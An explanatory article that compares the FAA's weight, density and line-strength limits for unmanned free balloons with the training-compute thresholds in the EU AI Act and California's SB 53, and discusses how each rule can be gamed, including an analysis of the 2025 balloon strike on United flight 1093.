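# US balloon weight and density limits compared with AI compute thresholds, and how each can be gamed

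## Why safety rules measure something other than danger

Many safety rules exempt small things. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts small unmanned balloons from most of its balloon regulation, and recent AI laws in the European Union and several US states exempt models that took little computation to train. Regulators are worried about harm, such as a payload striking an airliner or a model helping someone attack a power grid. But the exemptions depend on something easier to measure, which is the payload's weight for balloons and the number of arithmetic operations used in training for AI models.

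Weather stations release latex balloons twice a day, each carrying a radiosonde, a small battery-powered instrument that measures the atmosphere as it rises and returns by parachute. The FAA's *Part 101 Modernization ARC Final Report* (2025), by an advisory committee on balloon rules, puts the typical radiosonde at under 3.5 ounces. The balloon regulation doesn't require operators to notify air traffic control of balloons that light. For heavier balloons, the eCFR's *Moored Balloons, Kites, Amateur Rockets, and Unmanned Free Balloons*, the government's online text of the regulation, requires notice 6 to 24 hours before launch, including the launch site, forecast path and expected landing place. Pilots still hear about some light balloons, because National Weather Service releases keep to a fixed schedule and the FAA's *Appendix F. Radiosonde/Unmanned Free Balloon Flights* calls for an announcement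 at least 30 minutes before a late or extra release.

In the AI counterpart, a company trains a language model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so this model falls just outside the definition, whatever it can do. The exclusion was deliberate, since a California Assembly committee analysis lists it among the changes to the bill. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25.

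The balloon regulation dates from the 1960s, and there is no sign that anyone writing AI laws had it in mind. The two are worth comparing because they share a structure and the balloon rule is simple enough to understand completely.

### Why regulators accept a substitute

A balloon's danger depends on whether an aircraft will cross its path, how fast, and which part of the aircraft the payload will hit, none of which anyone knows at launch. A model's danger depends on its abilities, who gets hold of it, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A regulator who waited to learn all of this would often learn it only after an accident. A kitchen scale, by contrast, gives a payload's weight in seconds, and an inspector who knows nothing about balloons can check it.

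In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make much the same case for counting operations. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, at almost no cost, from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the design or the data, which the developer would rather keep secret. They add that the count rises with the developer's spending, so a well-placed threshold exempts start-ups and university groups.

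Other measures track danger more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any model or system that is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. But nobody can run those tests before a model exists, and the paper notes that regulators more often draw their lines by computation, revenue or spending. The number of users is another possible measure, but it is known only after release. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between how easy something is to measure and how closely it tracks the risk. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only modest duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should then decide what stronger precautions the developer must take.

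### The parts of a threshold rule

A *hazard* is the harm a thing could do and how likely it is to do it. The main hazard of a balloon is a collision with an aircraft, and one hazard of an AI model is its use in a large cyberattack. Safety rules are ultimately meant to reduce hazards.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the hazard. Payload weight is a proxy in the balloon rule. In AI laws the usual proxy is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

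A *trigger* is a condition that brings duties into force when met, and a *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which that happens. Carrying a payload package of more than six pounds is a trigger in the balloon rule, and six pounds is its threshold. Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations is a trigger in the EU's AI Act, and 10^25 is the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, uses "threshold" for the entire decision rule. It helps to keep the two terms separate because a legislature can change the number or what counts toward it without changing the other.

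A *tier* is a group of regulated things with its own duties. The FAA's committee sorts unmanned free balloons, which drift with the wind and have no engine or line to the ground, into two tiers. Class 1 balloons meet none of the triggers, and their operators have only a general duty not to create a hazard. Class 2 balloons meet at least one trigger, and their operators must also give notice, track the flight and carry equipment for ending it. The class names come from the committee, which has recommended that the FAA add them to the regulation. The EU's AI Act has a tier for general-purpose models and a stricter one for those with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

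The committee estimates that about 99% of the roughly 78,000 balloon flights in the United States each year belong to Class 1, so the threshold lets nearly all of them through.

### Any-of and all-of rules

A rule with several triggers needs a word to join them, and the choice between "or" and "and" can matter as much as the numbers. An *any-of rule* applies when at least one trigger is met. An *all-of rule* applies only when every one of them is. With two triggers, A and B, there are four cases:

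| Trigger A met? | Trigger B met? | Does an any-of rule apply? | Does an all-of rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two kinds of rule give different results only in the middle rows, where a balloon or a model is over one limit and under the other.

The balloon rule applies when a balloon meets any one of four triggers, which concern the payload's weight, its density and the strength of the line that holds it. The EU's systemic-risk tier works the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two routes into it. A model can pass 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption that the provider may contest, or the Commission can designate it.

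Most of SB 53's duties apply only if two conditions are both met: the model took more than 10^26 operations, and the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Commission also uses a two-part test to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must have used more than 10^23 operations in training and be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

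Any one of four triggers is enough to regulate a balloon, so an exempt balloon has to stay within all four limits. A balloon with a two-pound payload is still regulated if the line holding the payload takes 60 pounds of force to break, because the limit for the line is 50. Under an all-of rule, which applies only when every condition is met, missing one condition is enough for exemption. A developer with revenue of $400 million escapes most of SB 53 however much computation it uses. *Gaming* a rule means getting under a threshold by a change that leaves the hazard about the same. It can take several changes under an any-of rule like the one for balloons, but never more than one under an all-of rule.

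Real rules also nest all-of conditions inside any-of lists. One of the four balloon triggers applies only to packages that are both heavier than four pounds and denser than a set limit. An operator can avoid that trigger by staying under either figure, but still has to avoid the other three.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a total, like the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

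At that rate a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so the true numbers are higher. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff and experiments. Computation has been getting cheaper for years.

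There is a standard shortcut for estimating the total. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes two operations plus four, or six for each parameter and each token:

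C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion), the estimate is

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

This total is over both the EU's threshold and California's. If the developer trains the same model on a fifth less text, 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total drops to 9.6 × 10^25, which makes it the model described at the start that SB 53 does not cover.

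Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have more training compute than a large one. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two real examples. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Training another with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

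The Commission offers this shortcut only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, so using the full parameter count would give too high a figure. The Commission also requires estimates to be accurate only to within 30%. For an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26, that means a range of 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, which is entirely above the EU's threshold but includes California's.

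Compute can also be estimated from hardware use. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Each chip has a top speed of about 300 trillion operations a second and ran at half of it, so the total is about 10^23 FLOP. The calculation doesn't require knowing the model's design, so a cloud provider could do it from its own records.

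### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can err by *catching the harmless* or by *missing the dangerous*. Some of both is unavoidable because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them into two groups. The trillion-parameter model does not become safe when its developer drops a fifth of the training text. The proxy may also rank things in the wrong order, so that a soft, bulky package counts as more dangerous than a small, hard one, or a large but clumsy model as more dangerous than a compact, capable one.

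Applying a safety rule to harmless cases costs money and occasionally reduces safety. The FAA's committee considered putting transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's position, on all exempt balloons, but advised against it. A radiosonde flight costs about $425. The transponder would add $4,500 to $7,000 and raise the payload from a few ounces to more than five pounds, which would make any collision worse.

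The harm from a rule that misses dangerous cases is harder to estimate, because it appears only when something goes wrong. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous things but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To miss fewer dangerous things while also catching fewer harmless ones, a regulator needs a proxy that tracks the hazard more closely, or a better combination of proxies. If a rule applies when any one of several triggers is met, adding a trigger can only widen its coverage, which reduces the risk of missing something dangerous but increases the risk of catching something harmless. Adding a condition to a rule that requires every condition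 to be met can only narrow its coverage. SB 53's revenue test is such a condition. It spares small companies the paperwork, but it also lets through any dangerous model they build.

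## The four limits that decide whether a US balloon is regulated

The balloon rule is short enough to work through with a scale, a ruler and a pencil. Its four triggers stand in section 101.1(a)(4) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the eCFR text of July 2026, the main balloon rules apply to any unmanned free balloon that does at least one of these things:

1. It carries a package that weighs more than four pounds and also has an areal density of more than three ounces per square inch.
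2. It carries a package that weighs more than six pounds.
3. It carries two or more packages that together weigh more than 12 pounds.
4. It holds its payload by a rope or other device that takes an impact force of more than 50 pounds to separate the payload from the balloon.

Below, these limits are called the density, package, total and line triggers. *Areal density*, termed "weight/size ratio" in the regulation, is the weight of a package divided by the area of its smallest face. Each of the five figures means "more than", so a 6.1-pound package meets the package trigger but a package of exactly six pounds does not.

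### Working the numbers

For a package that weighs W pounds and has a smallest face of A square inches,

areal density = 16 × W ÷ A

in ounces per square inch, since a pound has 16 ounces. The density trigger is an all-of condition, which needs both W above 4 and this ratio above 3, and it matters only in a narrow range. Below four pounds it can't apply, and above six pounds the package trigger already does. Between the two, the operator has to make the smallest face large enough, at least 16 × W ÷ 3 square inches. That is 21.3 square inches for a package just over four pounds, 26.7 for five pounds and 32 for six. A face the size of a 4-by-6-inch photograph is just enough for a package of four and a half pounds.

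| Payload | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One 5 lb package, smallest face 20 sq in | 80 oz ÷ 20 = 4.0 oz per sq in | Regulated (density trigger) |
| One 5 lb package, smallest face 30 sq in | 80 oz ÷ 30 = 2.7 oz per sq in | Exempt |
| One 3.9 lb metal bar, smallest face 2 sq in | 62.4 oz ÷ 2 = 31.2 oz per sq in, but under 4 lb | Exempt |
| One 10 lb package | Over 6 lb | Regulated (package trigger) |
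| Two 5 lb packages, smallest faces 30 sq in | 2.7 oz per sq in each, 10 lb in total | Exempt |
| One 1 lb package on a line that separates at 60 lb | Line over 50 lb | Regulated (line trigger) |

(All but the last assume a line within the 50-pound limit.)

The metal bar is exempt because it weighs a little under four pounds, even though its areal density is ten times what the rule allows for a five-pound box. If made of steel, it would be about seven inches long. It does not exceed any of the other limits. An operator could hang three such bars as separate packages, 11.7 pounds of steel in total, and the balloon would still be exempt.

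Whether the ten-pound payload is regulated depends on how the operator packs it. The total-weight trigger is an *aggregation rule*, a provision that adds separate parts together before comparing them with a threshold. Because its limit is twice the limit for a single package, an operator who divides a load can carry up to six pounds more without exceeding either limit. Part 101 doesn't define "package" or set a minimum distance between packages, so it is unclear how far apart two boxes must hang to count as two.

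A package's shape can matter more than its density. A five-pound foam tube 30 inches long with 4-by-4-inch ends has a smallest face of 16 square inches, so its areal density is 5.0 ounces per square inch and the balloon is regulated. A five-pound cube with 5.2-inch sides has a smallest face of 27 square inches and an areal density of just under 3.0, so the balloon is exempt, even though the cube is more than three times as dense as the tube. The measure suits a package that strikes something end-on, with all its weight behind the smallest face.

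The ratio is harder to determine for rounded packages. The regulation refers to the ratio "on any surface" and then divides the weight by the area of the smallest one. For a box these agree, because the smallest face always gives the highest ratio. A five-pound steel ball, about 3.2 inches across, has only one surface, with an area of 33 square inches. On a literal reading, its ratio is 2.4 ounces per square inch and it passes. Using the ball's cross-section instead, as an engineer probably would, raises the ratio to nearly 10. Part 101 doesn't specify which area to use.

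Some operators fly payloads in the range where the density trigger decides whether a balloon is regulated. According to the FAA's *Part 101 Modernization Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), researchers at national laboratories and universities fly solar hot-air balloons called heliotropes, usually 3 to 10 metres across, that float at around 60,000 feet. Their payloads typically weigh more than four pounds, yet the committee counts them among exempt balloons. To stay exempt, a researcher with a five-pound payload has to put it in a fairly large box or divide it between smaller ones. The balloon's size doesn't matter, because all four triggers concern the payload and its suspension.

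### The line between balloon and payload

The line in the fourth trigger is the cord that joins the payload to the balloon, not a tether to the ground. Balloons tethered to the ground are called "moored" balloons and come under a separate subpart, which regulates those that measure over six feet across or can hold over 115 cubic feet of gas.

The line trigger is the only one that doesn't depend on weight. The operator of the one-pound package in the table can make the balloon exempt by switching to a cord, or adding a weak link, that separates at 50 pounds or less. A line at that limit can still hold about four times the heaviest exempt payload, 12 pounds, which leaves some room for a safe attachment.

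The regulation doesn't specify a test for "impact force", though a cord may break at a different load when struck than when pulled slowly. The 50-pound figure also determines which trailing radio antennas on regulated balloons need streamers.

### What regulated balloons must do

An operator whose balloon meets any trigger takes on all of subpart D, the set of rules for unmanned free balloons. The advance notice to air traffic control is only the beginning. Besides the launch site and the forecast path, it must include:

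- the balloon's identification and cruising altitude
- the launch time, to within 30 minutes
- the size of the balloon, the weight of the payload, and the lengths of the line and any antenna
- the duration of the flight.

Scientists studying a solar or cosmic disturbance may give as little as 30 minutes' notice instead of six hours. Every operator must also report the launch as soon as it happens, or report that it was cancelled.

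Other limits concern where and when the balloon may fly. It may not fly below 2,000 feet in the controlled airspace around an airport without permission from air traffic control. It must keep clear of built-up areas and open-air crowds during its first 1,000 feet of climb. It may not operate at any altitude where clouds cover more than half the sky, or below 60,000 feet where visibility is under five miles. The operator must also make sure that nothing endangers people or property when it lands.

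The equipment rules are the most expensive to follow. A regulated balloon needs at least two independent devices for cutting the payload loose and two independent ways of ending the flight of the envelope, which is the balloon itself. The operator must use them if the weather becomes worse than the rules allow or a fault makes the flight dangerous. The envelope must reflect radar. At night, below 60,000 feet, the balloon and everything attached to it need flashing lights that pilots can see from five miles away. By day, a line longer than 50 feet needs bright bands or streamers, but a brightly coloured open parachute of that length does not.

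During the flight, the operator must record the balloon's position at least every two hours and tell air traffic control immediately if two hours pass without a recorded position. An hour before the descent, the operator must give controllers the balloon's position and altitude and a forecast of where and when it will land. The operator must also notify them when the flight ends.

The FAA can waive these duties case by case, and most don't apply inside restricted areas, where the agency in charge of the airspace sets its own conditions. The FAA's committee found that hardly any weather products include cloud cover and visibility high in the atmosphere, so operators can't tell whether they are meeting the weather limits there. It recommended keeping those limits only for launch, landing and low altitudes. It also recommended replacing the radar reflector with a transponder, because the automated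 systems that process radar signals often remove a balloon's echo before a controller sees it.

Subpart D applies the same rules to regulated balloons of every weight and sets no maximum payload. The committee divided the roughly 810 regulated flights a year into three groups for its own analysis. About 500 carry less than 100 pounds and typically cost more than $10,000 each. Another 300 carry between 100 and 1,000 pounds and cost more than $100,000 each. Around ten carry more than 1,000 pounds and cost more than $1 million each.

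An operator who goes from 6.0 pounds to 6.1 therefore takes on the same duties as one who launches half a ton. A small change in a proxy that brings a large change in cost or duties is called a *notch*. The transponder proposal would make this notch steeper, since the equipment would be a small expense on a million-dollar flight and a large one on a balloon just over the limit. The committee acknowledged that the requirement would always put the lightest regulated balloons at a disadvantage, but judged this necessary for safety until cheaper equipment exists.

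### The duty that binds every balloon

Section 101.7, "Hazardous operations", applies even to balloons that meet none of the four triggers. It forbids operating an unmanned free balloon in a way that creates a hazard to other people or their property, and dropping objects from one if that creates a hazard. The section also covers moored balloons, kites and amateur rockets, however small. A *backstop duty* is a general duty like this one that applies even to those below every threshold.

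Unlike the four limits, section 101.7 concerns the hazard itself. The operator with the 3.9-pound steel bar is within all four limits and could still violate the section, for instance by letting the bar come down on a crowded beach. But the section contains no number and no definition of a hazard, so an operator can't confirm that a flight complies by weighing the payload, and an inspector will usually have a case only after something has gone wrong. The section also imposes no advance duties, such as notifying a controller, carrying a light or tracking the flight.

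The committee reads section 101.7 as the only duty on exempt balloons, but some people have taken the whole of subpart D to apply to every balloon. Section 101.1 limits the rules to balloons that exceed at least one of the four limits, but section 101.31, which opens subpart D, refers to "the operation of unmanned free balloons" without that restriction, which led to the broader reading. The committee wants to write Class 1 and Class 2 into the regulation partly to clear this up.

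It is also unclear whether part 91, which contains the general flight rules for aircraft, applies to exempt balloons. Part 91 excludes anything that subpart B, C or D of part 101 governs, and the committee concludes that part 91 doesn't apply to any of the balloons it studied. But the committee also says that subpart D doesn't govern exempt balloons, so the exclusion, read strictly, may not cover them.

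Many people who launch balloons have never heard of these limits. The committee looked at kits for sale online, which typically cost $400 to $700, and found that few if any mention part 101. It thinks many operators break the rules without knowing it.

### Where the numbers came from

The first version of the rule, which the Federal Aviation Agency (as the FAA was then called) proposed in February 1961, was stricter. The agency wanted to regulate free balloons because their use was spreading. The Department of Defense had sponsored most flights until then, but more private organisations and government agencies were planning their own. The proposal, *Operation of Moored Balloons, Kites, Unmanned Free Balloons, Rockets and Missiles* (1961), already had four triggers, any one of which would have brought a balloon under the rule: reinforcement of any kind, a balloon assembly (the envelope and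 its fittings) of more than 18 pounds, a payload of more than four pounds, or a lighter payload on a line that took more than 50 pounds of force to break.

This draft defined "payload" broadly, as everything in the air apart from the balloon assembly, including cables, antennas and parachutes. It also placed severe restrictions on regulated balloons, which could not fly at night or within a mile of a cloud. They had to climb at 500 feet per minute or faster and, because most aircraft flew lower, stay above 44,000 feet except on the way up and down. Each needed three separate means of cutting the payload loose, triggered by a clock, by air pressure and by radio, and a qualified meteorologist had to forecast its path.

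Civil aviation groups generally supported the proposal. Scientists who used balloons objected to varying degrees, and most of them wrote that it would seriously affect their research. Some opponents mistakenly thought the agency meant to ban payloads of more than four pounds. The agency later explained that the triggers only determined which flights had to follow the rules. It held a public hearing on 7 December 1961. In March 1962 it finalized the uncontroversial part of the proposal separately, in *Operation Rules for Moored Balloons and Kites* (Federal Aviation Agency, 1962), and announced that it would issue a new notice for free balloons because meeting the objections would change the rule substantially.

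That notice, the Federal Aviation Agency's *Operation Rules for Unmanned Free Balloons*, came out on 1 November 1962 and contained all the current numbers.

| What the trigger measures | 1961 draft | 1962 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Any reinforcement, or more than 18 lb with fittings | No limit |
| Single package | More than 4 lb | More than 6 lb, or more than 4 lb if above 3 oz per sq in |
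| Whole payload | More than 4 lb | More than 12 lb, if in two or more packages |
| Line | More than 50 lb | More than 50 lb |

Every balloon regulated under the 1962 draft would also have been regulated under the 1961 draft, but many kinds became exempt, including a light instrument carried by a 20-pound envelope, a bulky five-pound box, and a 12-pound payload in two suitable packages. The agency also dropped the 44,000-foot minimum altitude and the ban on night flights, relying instead on notice, tracking, lights and markings.

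The stated purpose of both drafts was to minimise the risk of collisions with aircraft. The later one added a second aim, to regulate balloons without making them less useful for research. The density condition looks like a compromise between the two aims. It keeps the old four-pound limit for compact packages, which seem more likely to damage an aircraft, and allows bulky ones two pounds more. This is an inference from the numbers, as the notice includes no test results and no calculation behind the three ounces or any other limit.

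The final rule, published in the Federal Register (1964) on 3 January 1964, gives no derivation of the four limits either. Its preamble, the explanation that an agency prints before a new rule, discusses eleven public comments in some detail. Six commenters, including NASA, the Air Line Pilots Association and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, endorsed the proposal as it stood. The others generally supported it but asked for changes, mostly about clouds, lights, streamers and transponders. None of the comments described in the preamble challenged the size of the limits.

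One comment, from the Department of the Army, did affect how the limits work. The 1962 draft called the density measure a "size/weight ratio" without saying how to compute it, and the Army asked for a clearer statement. The agency reversed the term to "weight/size" and added the instruction to divide the total weight by the area of the smallest surface. The final rule also changed "force" to "impact force", which the preamble does not mention.

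The published notices don't show whether the limits of four, six and 12 pounds came from engineering, from what scientists were already flying, or from bargaining between the two sides. If anyone did calculate the limits, the most likely place to find the calculation is the record of the 1961 hearing, because the agency wrote that it had used information from the hearing to develop the new proposal.

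The rule took effect on 3 April 1964, and the five figures have not changed since, though the duties attached to them have. The 1964 version required one device for ending a flight, while the current version requires two for the payload and two for the envelope. The backstop duty in section 101.7 was also added later. The eCFR dates that section to June 1974, and the 1964 triggers do not refer to it. The 1964 rule also removed unmanned free balloons from part 91, so for about ten years neither part 91 nor part 101 seems to have placed any duty on the operator of an exempt balloon.

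The Air Force and the Air Transport Association had asked for transponders on balloons in the most tightly controlled airspace. In the 1964 preamble, the agency promised to propose such a requirement for certain balloons because several had already flown successfully with the equipment. In 2025 no balloon was yet required to carry a transponder, and the FAA's committee was recommending the requirement for Class 2.

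The one recent attempt to reconsider the limits came in 2017, when an earlier advisory committee recommended that the FAA study again what payload weight, balloon size and density of materials would be acceptably safe without further rules. The 2025 committee advised against the study because it had found no evidence that the current dividing line between the classes was causing safety problems.

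### Three classes instead of two

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency whose standards most of the world's air traffic follows, classifies free balloons as light, medium or heavy. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Classification of Unmanned Free Balloons* sets out the same classes in metric units. A balloon is heavy if it meets any one of four criteria that closely resemble the American ones.

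| Trigger | US limit | Limit for the heavy class | Heavy limit in US units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense package | More than 4 lb and more than 3 oz per sq in | 2 kg or more and more than 13 g per sq cm | 4.4 lb and 2.96 oz per sq in |
| Any package | More than 6 lb | 3 kg or more | 6.6 lb |
| Whole payload | More than 12 lb, in two or more packages | 6 kg or more | 13.2 lb |
| Line | More than 50 lb | 230 newtons or more | 51.7 lb |

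The American density limit of three ounces per square inch equals 13.2 grams per square centimetre. The international limits for heavy balloons are therefore slightly looser than the American ones for weight and for the line, and slightly tighter for density. These differences can change how a balloon is classified. A 4.2-pound steel bar with an end of two square inches makes a balloon regulated in the United States, but at 1.9 kilograms it is under the international two-kilogram limit, so the balloon counts as light.

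The larger difference is the medium class. It covers balloons with two or more packages that together weigh at least four kilograms (8.8 pounds) but less than six, if they meet none of the heavy triggers. A balloon with a single package can never be medium, because a package of three kilograms or more makes the balloon heavy, and a lighter one falls below the four-kilogram minimum. According to the FAA's committee, operators of medium balloons must notify air traffic control of the launch but otherwise follow the rules for light ones. Heavy balloons are subject to rules much like those in subpart D, but must also carry a transponder where ground stations can pick up its signal.

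The payload of two five-pound boxes falls into this middle class. Each box weighs 2.27 kilograms and, with a smallest face of 30 square inches, has an areal density of 11.7 grams per square centimetre, so neither counts as heavy. Together they weigh 4.5 kilograms, so under the international scheme the operator must notify air traffic control. In the United States the same balloon is exempt and can be launched without notice. If the operator adds another four pounds, all of subpart D applies in the United States, where there were no advance duties before, while the international scheme adds larger duties to the notification it already required.

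The committee has recommended filling the gap differently, by keeping two classes and requiring a launch notice for Class 1 balloons too. Operators would file the notice through a simple website, with shorter notice allowed for unscheduled weather flights and an exclusion for party balloons. A balloon carrying a 3.5-ounce radiosonde would then need a launch notice, as would one carrying two five-pound boxes. The international scheme requires notice only from the medium class up.

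## How well weight and density track the danger to aircraft

No published document derives the four limits, but the mechanics of a collision suggest what each of them is for. When an aircraft hits a payload, the energy available to do damage is

E = ½ × m × v²

where m is the payload's mass in kilograms, v is the closing speed in metres per second, and E is in joules. The closing speed is the rate at which the two approach each other. A free balloon drifts with the air around it, so the wind cancels out and the closing speed is simply the aircraft's speed through the air. For an airliner in the cruise that is a little over 240 metres per second. A four-pound payload then carries about 53 kilojoules (kJ), roughly the energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 30 kilometres per hour.

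At a given speed, a payload's kinetic energy is proportional to its weight, so the weight limits rank payloads correctly. A six-pound package carries 50% more energy than a four-pound one. Speed matters more, because doubling it quadruples the energy.

Areal density describes how concentrated the impact is. The energy behind each square inch of the striking face is ½ × areal density × v², so at a given speed v it is proportional to areal density. A package at the regulation's limit of three ounces per square inch would hit a cruising airliner with about 2.5 kJ per square inch if it struck with its smallest face, which is the worst case.

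If the line holds after the impact, the aircraft drags the balloon along, and the pull adds to the load. The line limit caps that pull by requiring the line to separate at 50 pounds. It does little to reduce the force of the impact itself, which is far larger. If a 2.4-pound bag crumples over four inches as it hits, the average force is around 70,000 pounds. A weak line probably helps most when a payload snags on a wing, propeller or tail and the balloon would otherwise stay attached.

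Weight and density each make sense as measures of danger, but there is no physical reason to ignore density in packages of four pounds or less. The exempt 3.9-pound steel bar would hit an airliner at cruising speed with 51 kJ, or about 26 kJ per square inch. The regulated five-pound box with a 20-square-inch face would hit with 66 kJ, but only 3.3 kJ per square inch.

### The collision over Utah

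On 16 October 2025, United Airlines flight 1093 from Denver to Los Angeles was cruising at 36,000 feet near Moab, Utah, when the captain saw an object in the distance. It hit the first officer's windshield before the captain could mention it. Glass showered both pilots and cut the captain's right arm. The cabin stayed pressurized, and the crew diverted the Boeing 737 to Salt Lake City, where it landed normally. None of the other 111 people on board was hurt.

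This account comes from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The NTSB asked for data on weather balloons, other aircraft and falling space debris in the area. WindBorne Systems, a California company that flies long-duration weather balloons, replied that it had lost contact with one of its balloons nearby. The balloon's last message gave its altitude as 35,936 feet, and the aircraft's recorder showed 36,002 feet at impact.

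WindBorne had already said publicly that the object was probably its balloon. The NTSB has not formally identified the object or given a cause. As of August 2026, its latest report on the accident was the preliminary one released on 20 November 2025.

The balloon was almost certainly exempt. According to WindBorne's *UA1093* (2025), it weighed 2.4 pounds at launch and grew lighter in flight as it dropped ballast. The payload therefore weighed at most 2.4 pounds. The density limit starts at four pounds, so it did not apply, however compact the payload was.

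The NTSB's figures are enough to work out the energy. The aircraft was heading southwest at 395 knots over the ground. The balloon was drifting the other way on a 73-knot wind. If they met exactly head-on, the closing speed was 468 knots, or 241 metres per second, and 2.4 pounds is 1.09 kilograms:

½ × 1.09 × 241² ≈ 32,000 joules, or 32 kJ.

This is an upper bound, since the tracks were not perfectly opposed and the balloon had been in the air for 19 hours.

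Aircraft designers already have a standard for objects of about this size, because birds often hit windshields. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Windshields and windows* requires the panes in front of an airliner's pilots to withstand a four-pound bird without penetration at the aircraft's design cruising speed at sea level. That speed varies by design. PlaneFYI's *Bird Strikes*, a page on a general aviation website, gives 350 knots as typical, which is good enough only for a rough comparison. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bird strike damage* requires an airliner to be able to fly on and land after an eight-pound bird hits its tail at the same design speed.

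| Object | Mass | Closing speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiosonde | 100 g (3.5 oz) | 241 m/s | 3 kJ |
| Four-pound bird, windshield test | 1.81 kg | 180 m/s | 29 kJ |
| WindBorne payload, at most | 1.09 kg (2.4 lb) | 241 m/s | 32 kJ |
| Payload at the four-pound limit | 1.81 kg | 241 m/s | 53 kJ |
| Eight-pound bird, tail test | 3.63 kg | 180 m/s | 59 kJ |
| Payload at the six-pound limit | 2.72 kg | 241 m/s | 79 kJ |

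(The bird figures assume a test speed of 350 knots.)

The payload over Utah carried about as much energy as the bird in the windshield test. A payload at the four-pound limit would carry nearly twice as much, because an airliner at cruising height moves through the air faster than the test requires. On these figures, a payload of about 2.2 pounds would match the test bird's energy.

Treating 2.2 pounds as the true safe limit would be a mistake, because energy is only one way to compare two impacts. The bird had more momentum (mass times speed), at 327 newton-seconds against at most 262 for the payload, so it gave the windshield a larger total push. A bird is also mostly water and spreads out across the glass, while a bag of sand may not.

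The test doesn't require that everyone in the cockpit be unharmed. The windshield on flight 1093 had an outer and an inner pane with layers of plastic between them, and the inner pane carried the structural load. The NTSB has not said whether the payload went through the windshield or which pane the broken glass came from. The cabin stayed pressurised, so the windshield may have done much of what the standard requires and still injured a pilot.

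According to Insurance Journal (2025), the damage surprised John Dean, WindBorne's chief executive, because the balloon was so light and its ballast was an ordinary bag of sand. The company had also designed it to be soft. It told the NTSB that the balloon had no large metal or stiff structural parts and that thin, weak plastic film held the fine-grained sand. The Spokesman-Review pointed out that the NTSB's first report leaves unclear how such a package broke the windshield.

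*Pilots were showered with glass in weather balloon strike, probe shows* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the strike could have been "really devastating" in the wrong situation. A payload of 3.9 pounds of steel would also be exempt, and it should do more damage than the 2.4 pounds of bagged sand in that strike because it would have at least 1.6 times the energy and hit a much smaller area.

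### What the limits leave out

Weight and density first leave out speed. An airliner on approach at 140 knots (72 metres per second) would hit a full 12-pound payload with 14 kJ of energy, less than half the energy of hitting WindBorne's 2.4 pounds at cruising speed. Weight ranks payloads correctly only if aircraft would meet them at the same speed. Airliners fly fastest through the air at high altitude, so a payload's altitude can matter as much as its weight.

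The regulation doesn't test for stiffness either. The average force in an impact is the energy divided by the distance over which the object and the aircraft give way. A bag that crumples over four inches exerts a quarter of the average force of a rigid block that stops in one inch, if both have the same weight and speed. The regulation treats the two alike, although areal density partly indicates stiffness, since metal parts tend to be both compact and stiff.

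The direction of the impact also matters, and the regulation can rate a safer shape as more dangerous. After the collision, WindBorne redesigned its ballast. Its *Hardware and Software Changes* (2025) describes a long, thin version that engineers nicknamed the "string bean", which hangs vertically. An aircraft in level flight would hit it from the side, spreading the blow over a greater area. But the regulation divides the weight by the area of the *smallest* face, which on a hanging column is the end, the part that an airliner is least likely to hit.

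Some illustrative numbers show the size of the effect. Take 2.4 pounds of sand, which fills about 40 cubic inches:

| Shape | Areal density by the regulation's method | Areal density from the side |
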